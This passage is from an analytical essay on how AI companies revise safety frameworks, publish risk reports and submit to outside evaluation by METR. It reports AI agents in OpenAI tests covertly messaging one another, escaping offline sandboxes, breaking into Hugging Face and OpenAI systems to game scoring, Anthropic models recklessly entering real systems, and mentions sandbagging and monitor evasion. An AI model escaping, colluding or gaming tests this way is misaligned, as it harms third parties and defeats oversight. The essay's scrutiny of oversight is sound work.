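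In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with the conditional promises to delay. Some readers apparently thought the new version ruled out pausing in other circumstances, so in April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can even without a safety policy.

Anthropic's main reason was its argument against pausing while competitors carry on. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also come to think that fixed lists of future safeguards were too rigid, and now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

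The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered safety promises from any AI company worthless. Williams and Freund thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it wouldn't keep, but they worried that other companies would use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

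Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it didn't break any rule by rewriting it. But a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company's business. If a company withdraws the promise once it sees that harm coming, employees and governments who relied on it had less protection than they thought. Anthropic did withdraw its promise openly and give its reasons, which is better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it.

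The rest of the policy's history doesn't run in one direction. Anthropic made the following changes, among others.

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests named in advance with a general case that a model is far from a threshold, and tested less often | Added a threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before reaching that level | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
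| May 2025 | Stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders | |
| April 2026 | | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Required unredacted risk reports to go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Required public notice of every redaction |

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised less about when it will stop, although it has promised to disclose more. The added disclosure makes the company easier to check, but a risk report can't by itself prevent a release.

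A change to a definition is harder to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that it would not count the AI research threshold as crossed if AI was dramatically speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress constant or slowing. An outsider might have thought this change was meant to keep Anthropic below the threshold, but four months later the company announced that it had met the threshold.

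OpenAI has also changed which risks its framework covers. The original framework counted a model as Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying that it didn't meet the criteria for severe harm and needed solutions from across society. It moved persuasion to its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi found this explanation unconvincing because needing society's help didn't free OpenAI from responsibility. In the same revision, OpenAI added several dangers to a list for further research, including models that deliberately do badly on tests or undermine safeguards.

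xAI made the most suspicious revision. According to SaferAI, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. An outsider would expect to see this if a company removed a rule because its model had failed to meet it, though a draft isn't a commitment and xAI may have had a good technical reason. SaferAI recommends that companies publish their changes and the reasons for them, because otherwise outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitments.

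### Is discretion sensible?

The best argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows how to write good rules. Tests go out of date quickly, so a company that commits to one in 2024 may be stuck with it in 2026, when it no longer measures anything important. If a rule is too strict, the company will be tempted to avoid triggering it or will abandon it.

Anthropic's experience supports this. Its first policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that the deadline led its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. The policy also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level, but Anthropic later admitted that it couldn't estimate that margin with confidence. The promise to pause is an even better example, because it lasted less than two and a half years and Anthropic never publicly invoked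 it.

But the argument justifies much less discretion than companies have kept. It explains why they don't commit to particular tests or numerical limits, but not why so few have an internal auditor or why it is often unclear who can veto a release. Banks and airlines worked out how to do those things long ago. SaferAI's scores fit this distinction. In risk analysis, where the science is immature, even the best provisions combined reach only 39%. In governance, where companies could borrow from other industries, the best provisions reach 75% but the median company is at 20%, a gap that immature science can't explain.

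A company can also keep its discretion while letting outsiders see how that discretion is used. It could write down a default rule, allow itself to depart from it, and promise to publish its reasons each time. OpenAI's duty to announce a relaxation works this way. Where the details are too sensitive to publish, an independent auditor could review them instead. Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough.

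Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argue by contrast that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A company following one usually keeps developing AI until a test suggests danger. That is reasonable only if the tests detect dangerous abilities early enough and the company can then build safeguards that work. If the science is too immature for firm rules, it may also be too immature to provide such tests and safeguards.

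The companies' own statements give this some support. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI had underestimated an unreleased model and so wasn't monitoring it when it broke into another company's systems in 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

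MIRI's objection also applies to the detailed rules that SaferAI would like. A framework with numerical thresholds and limits could imply even more unjustified confidence than a vague one if the numbers were guesses. More specific promises would make companies easier to hold to account without making the tests more accurate.

There isn't yet enough evidence about results to settle the argument. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says there is limited evidence of how well such measures work in practice. SaferAI's estimate of the benefit of better frameworks assumes that a framework's quality is linked to lower risk, but nobody has shown that a company scoring 34% is safer than one scoring 18%.

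If MIRI's researchers are right, developers should bear the burden of proof, as they do in a safety case. Anthropic comes fairly close to this in its list for the industry, where it asks developers for strong arguments that catastrophe is unlikely. It therefore seems to agree with its critics about much of what safety would require, but it has promised to meet that standard only when its competitors are far behind or are meeting it too.

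## Do risk reports and system cards look for danger?

A framework works only if someone notices when a model has become dangerous. To test for this, a company has to choose which threat to look for, how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, what to compare the results with, and how big a difference counts as dangerous. Any of these choices can make the published conclusion more reassuring than it should be.

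Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model would help a beginner make a known pathogen. It gives volunteers a written exercise and will call the model dangerous if it more than doubles the share of steps they get right. In this invented example, volunteers get 15% of the steps right with only the internet and 25% with last year's models. With the new model, they get 30% if testers have spent a day setting it up and 45% if specialists have spent a month.

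| Effort to bring out the model's ability | Compared with the internet alone | Compared with last year's models |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| A month | 3.0 times | 1.8 times |

Only one of the four results is above the line. A company could publish any of the other three without writing anything false.

### Where the answer can tilt

Every developer has to choose which threats to focus on. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. This is a sensible place to start, but these tests can't reveal dangers in the other fields.

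A model may also do worse on a test than it could, because the testers prompted it badly or because it is holding back. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was holding back. METR used AI to read the model's written reasoning. This exposed many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't holding back. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

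That check depends on reasoning that people or other models can follow. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's chain of thought had become substantially harder to monitor, which is a reason to trust reassuring test results a little less.

The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. If each of five models makes an attacker 30% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single increase looks dramatic, but the fifth model makes success 3.7 times as likely as it was at the start. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons avoids this problem because its baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

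The decision rule can fail when the tests become too easy, because a model that scores nearly full marks may be just above the level the test can measure or far above it. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had become that easy by August, and the company still rated the risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

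Once that happens, a company has to rely more on judgement and on asking its staff. The LessWrong user wunan quoted a critic of an earlier Claude system card, who complained that all the AI research tests were close to their limit and that the heaviest users reported a median doubling of their productivity. The critic thought those reports were probably inflated, but that Anthropic had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

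### Who has to prove what

A test can find no evidence that a model is dangerous without ruling out that it is. If a model tries an attack ten times and fails every time, the testers have no evidence of danger. But a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of twenty, so at the usual 95% confidence level the testers can't rule out a success rate of about a quarter. To rule out a rate above 1%, they would need about 300 failures in a row, and they would still have to assume that they are as skilled and persistent as a real attacker.

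If a company may release a model whenever it has found no evidence of danger, its critics have to prove that the danger exists, and the company can make that harder by testing less. The company would have a reason to test more if it had to rule out the danger before release.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution. Both companies accepted some drawbacks to their products without proof that the danger was real.

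Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations also put the burden on developers. For models that can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to consider that AI systems may have manipulated much of the evidence.

Saying "We cannot rule it out" can also be defensive. After a disaster, the company could point to the sentence and say it had warned everyone. As models improve, companies will be able to rule out less, and readers will learn very little from the phrase unless the company also acts to reduce the danger.

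### Two system cards

Anthropic reached a reassuring conclusion about automated AI research in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026. OpenAI reached an alarming conclusion about cyberattacks when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

| | Claude Mythos 5.2 and automated AI research | GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | The model is Critical |
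| Evidence | It doesn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers | In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks |
| What would have changed the conclusion | An ability to replace all those staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself had plausibly caused | A need for people to guide each step, or success only against poorly protected systems |
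| What is missing | A full account of the pace of progress, which Anthropic planned to publish later | Proof that the safeguards will hold, which a test of the model's abilities can't supply |

OpenAI needed only a few successful attacks to show that an ability exists. Anthropic was claiming that something hadn't happened, which is harder to prove.

It is especially hard here because half of the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole rather than any one model. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if that progress ran at double the normal rate, which it defines as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be 9-fold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold in a year. Making researchers twice as productive isn't enough, since twice the effort may not produce twice the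 progress.

Testing Mythos 5.2 couldn't settle whether AI was speeding up AI research, because the evidence that mattered was the trend across many models, including some that Anthropic hadn't released. Readers who wanted to know about that trend got an answer about the newest model instead.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

Anthropic has asked METR several times whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions, and METR has sometimes said it does not. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are poorly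 calibrated when they answer such surveys. Anthropic's argument also missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR later updated its review to add that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

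A report can also be well argued and wrong about the facts. In August, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months with the filters against biological weapons switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company hadn't noticed the gap when it wrote its February report, and it has now downgraded the verdict it gave itself there. The Nimrod safety case similarly relied on fire protection that didn't exist. Anthropic, however, found its error itself and published it, and nothing in the coverage suggests that the gap led to a catastrophe.

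In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but had changed his mind. He would have expected mistakes at least this bad, but wouldn't have expected Anthropic to reveal them all, assuming it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. The filter gap is a fairly strong example of the damaging disclosure that a company trying to reduce harm would make, although a company with that many contractor chats can't count on keeping it secret.

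Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should start by producing new evidence rather than by checking companies' claims, because the claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Investigators should publish as much of this evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publishing it would also let people judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

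### Late and missing cards

A system card can't inform early decisions about a new model if it comes out weeks after the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research at the start of February 2025 and published the system card more than three weeks later.

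A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI published no separate card for GPT-4.1 that April because it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one in August. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, told critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results.

OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if a model is weaker than one the company has already tested and documented. Google's is harder to accept, because members of the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calling a release experimental doesn't make it safer. These delays show that a company could treat publishing the card as less urgent than the launch, though they don't prove that any company skipped its tests.

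### METR's work inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far examined how much AI is speeding up AI research, a question the Mythos 5.2 card also addressed. METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's work, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

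METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try those models itself and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covered only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention the uncertainty or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

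| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing those scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Staff polls about their own productivity | About 12 times |

The poll measures something different. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail. But the other three rows also leave plenty of room for choice. For instance, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was.

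METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2. If AI contributes 0.8 of the extra unit, progress without AI would run at 1.2, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's threshold. If progress now runs at 3 units, the same calculation gives about 2.1 times, which is above it. The calculation is rough, but it shows why METR's estimate didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

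Readers can't check much of this for themselves. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

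Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If faster AI progress is dangerous, withholding those details may reduce harm. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell how many it would have made for safety alone.

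METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. Anthropic had publicly described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. Its central estimate in the private version was a factor of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

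Both versions could be accurate, but they would give readers very different impressions, and the public wording was more reassuring than the evidence behind it. The uncertainty was so large that the difference between 1.97 and 2 didn't matter in practice, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

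### The terms of access

On 15 October, while METR was still working on that assessment, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that the team has six members, with company computers and desks. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

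This is a large change from the terms of a smaller review that METR published five days later but conducted under an earlier agreement. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

| | Earlier review of misalignment risk | Assessment of faster AI research | Placement announced in October |
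|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report only | Interviews and internal data, with some requests open to refusal | Nearly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk team |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | METR controlled its conclusions | Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact any part, but redacted nothing | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence | Anthropic says it can't publish information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive |

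Anthropic has no veto, so it can't suppress an unfavorable conclusion, but it may still be able to remove the reasons given for it. The second category in the October announcement, commercially sensitive information, is broad. Anthropic's examples include computing power and training, which an evaluator needs to discuss to explain why AI progress is speeding up.

Anthropic has used these two categories before. For a pilot risk report in 2025, it let METR read all the redacted text and asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In November 2026, METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

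OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its safeguards, though for a narrower purpose. According to METR's list of its publications, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A company learns what to repair from a test like this, which it may not learn from an opinion about the quality of its paperwork.

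### A threshold met by expectation

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The announcement was in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Zinner traced how the company's position had changed in the weeks before.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic told investors or the public |
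|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | Its newest released model had not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

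The policy allows this because Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it either observes or expects a doubling. That rule is good for safety because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models, so a company that waits for the scores will start preparing too late. If Anthropic had wanted to delay the declaration, it could have cited the uncertainty in METR's estimates.

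But outsiders are even less able to check an expectation than an observation. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It had also stopped METR from publishing material that included forecasts for future models. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

A company lists risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them. That is a defensive reason to disclose a risk, but it doesn't explain why the company would build a threshold that it could meet by expectation.

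### Inviting a critic

Blame avoidance alone doesn't explain well why Anthropic gave METR so much access. In May, METR had publicly told the company that its argument about automated research didn't hold up. A company that wanted only a favourable opinion would have found another reviewer. Anthropic instead gave METR more data, which METR used to report that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public knows the 1.97 figure only because Anthropic showed METR the private report and let METR publish it.

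However, the invitation was made under some outside pressure. By October, Anthropic's chief executive had publicly promised stronger independent assessment, and the company had signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside evaluators. By then, turning evaluators away would have been embarrassing. METR also depends on companies for access. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all given it access and free use of their models.

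The arrangement could protect Anthropic from blame even if METR is completely honest. Anthropic can cite METR's agreement that the risk in July was low, while readers can't examine much of the evidence. Anthropic also influences which questions METR can answer, because it decides what to redact and could refuse requests during the autumn assessment. Cotra had argued six weeks earlier that readers shouldn't have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions, but they largely have to trust METR's judgement that the risk was low.

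On balance, the access is better evidence that Anthropic is trying to reduce harm than the redactions are that it is trying to avoid blame, because the redactions have a plausible safety purpose and the access exposed Anthropic to criticism it could have avoided. The case would be stronger if an evaluator with no stake in Anthropic's sales decided which redactions were justified, since they could separate details that would help a rival build faster models from those that would only embarrass the company.

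## What have companies done when safety was costly?

Anthropic risked embarrassment by opening its private data to METR. Other safety decisions have used companies' computing power, delayed their products or reduced their sales. Such decisions are better evidence of a company's purpose if the company made them before the public was watching.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

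Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked for themselves whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them for each company using only what it had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company scored a point on a question only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

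The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over 50%.

Security is expensive and outsiders can't see it, so companies that mainly wanted to avoid blame would probably neglect it. The study can't show that they did, because it scored what companies published, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The study would also give full marks to a company that described its security well but ran it badly.

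Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each promise, partly to show whether the promise changed anything. Outsiders would learn more from these reports than from the scores, because OpenAI might have done most of what earned it 83% even if it had promised nothing.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections that its policy required for models able to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models but couldn't rule it out in Opus 4, though it hadn't confirmed it either. The protections included filters that checked conversations for help with such weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights.

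No accident had happened, and outsiders hadn't seen the test results. But they knew about Anthropic's policy and its February warning, in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that its next model might well need these protections. This is fairly good evidence that the framework worked, since it specified what to do in a doubtful case and Anthropic did it.

But the policy and the warning also made it harder to defend doing nothing. If someone had later used an unprotected Opus 4 to make a weapon, a lawyer could have shown the February warning to a jury. A framework can prevent harm by making inaction embarrassing, in which case it serves to avoid both blame and harm.

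The decision required engineering time and computing power, and some customers had harmless requests blocked, but it didn't stop the launch. It counts somewhat against Anthropic that it had dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard earlier that month, just before it had to meet that standard.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking exercises, some of which may have been impossible. It had left off many of the safeguards it uses for the public, to see what the models could do. The models ran as agents, which can take actions on computers by themselves, and they were supposed to work separately and offline. Instead they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

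OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Of the roughly 1,200 agents they found on the improvised message board, about 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already worked out how to produce answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

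A research model that OpenAI never intended to release led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. According to Constantin, OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble but didn't run them on these tests because it had underestimated the research model. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

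This exposed a gap in the framework, which requires the strongest safeguards only after OpenAI has judged a model dangerous. OpenAI hadn't rated the research model Critical, although the model had found and combined previously unknown security flaws without anyone directing it, which comes close to the definition of that rating.

OpenAI's account and Axios' reporting make it possible to compare what people inside the company saw with what the public knew.

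| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | Nothing |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after an outage, and tests resumed after repairs | Nothing |
| 8–13 July | Agents got online again and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't notice | Nothing |
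| 16 July | OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents | The same |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepted responsibility in public | OpenAI's agents had done it |

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May, late June and early July, before the break-in. Nobody outside the company was watching, and the work continued. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident became public. The timing suggests that publicity made the difference, but does not prove it.

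But OpenAI had also learned something in between. The leaders who handled the July repairs didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. An agent leaving notes for other agents is also much less alarming than hundreds of agents inside another company's servers. The May and June decisions are better evidence of poor communication than of indifference. The Nimrod safety case was similar, in that the people who wrote it weren't the people who knew about the leaks.

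OpenAI's admission on 21 July is weak evidence of whether it was trying to avoid blame or harm. Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack to OpenAI, so even a company that cared only about avoiding blame would probably have made the same admission.

OpenAI's 26 August report is more informative. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it disclosed the missed warnings and revealed that agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI also admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of behaviour. Outsiders would have struggled to discover any of this on their own. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI that same week, so investigators might eventually have forced some of it out, but OpenAI had promised the report at least eight days before publishing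 it.

But OpenAI limited the outside investigation. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which covers what the agents did to Hugging Face but leaves out the warnings that staff saw in May and June. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its own account of events, but the public must rely mostly on what OpenAI says about those earlier decisions.

OpenAI probably didn't stage the incident to show off its models' hacking skills, though Fortune (2026) reported in July that some people in the industry wondered whether it had. The company's president, Greg Brockman, did say that the attack showed how good the models were at cybersecurity. But a month later OpenAI admitted that it had missed the warnings and lost control of part of its own network, which a company staging an advertisement would be unlikely to admit.

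### Anthropic checks its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says OpenAI's incident sparked this admission and a similar one from Meta. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

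A rival's very public failure seems to have prompted Anthropic to look. If Anthropic's routine monitoring had worked well, it would have caught the break-ins when they happened. Confessing is also easier when a rival has just confessed to something worse, and the companies whose systems the models had entered might have found traces of the break-ins anyway.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents is more to its credit. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged that the models had misbehaved by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Anthropic could instead have blamed the configuration mistake, which is easy to fix and doesn't reflect badly on the models. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had little to gain from volunteering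 that its products could be reckless.

### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

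OpenAI described further measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The measures affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results.

| Measure | What it cost |
|---|---|
| Pausing reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | About two weeks |
| Holding back the largest planned training run | A delay that lasted until 28 August |
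| Monitoring models of Sol's ability or higher whenever they use tools in training or tests | Roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models |
| Moving risky work into more isolated systems | "Great cost and delays", with no figure given |

The 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If running the models in a set of tests costs $50 million, monitoring adds about $10 million. A company that spends half of its computing budget on monitored work would lose a tenth of the whole budget. Monitoring is still a large recurring cost, and the money pays for a control rather than a document. By comparison, experts guessed that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack had cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

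OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof from stopping a test to continuing it. In June, staff who received an alert could let a test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. Now, if the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

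### Why did it pause?

OpenAI gave different accounts of its reasons. On 18 August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reported. But its post that day listed the incident first among two developments that had made the work more urgent. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause had come after the incident and that it had used the pause to harden its training systems. Brockman linked the incident to the safety changes even more directly. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, he wrote that the incident had shown that OpenAI underestimated its models' cyber abilities, and that it was strengthening its requirements "accordingly".

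The incident most likely led to the immediate shutdown of risky work, and the framework to the extra restrictions on Astra. The incident probably also led to the two-week pause, but OpenAI didn't give the pause's start date in its posts. If the pause began in July, Astra's test results can't have caused it, because OpenAI didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until 6 August.

The Astra announcement looks more like a framework working as intended. Outsiders knew about Hugging Face but had no access to Astra's test results, and OpenAI published its conclusion within a day of reaching it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it would have been weeks or perhaps months before anyone could have blamed it.

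The incident still made a lower rating harder to defend. OpenAI knew Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was public knowledge that Sol had helped attack a real company. Rating Astra as no more dangerous than Sol would have looked absurd after another accident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement.

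On 14 August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed break-ins and faced public scrutiny, but only OpenAI paused, so publicity alone doesn't explain its decision. However, OpenAI's incident was more serious, because its agents had got around the barriers meant to keep them offline, while Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake.

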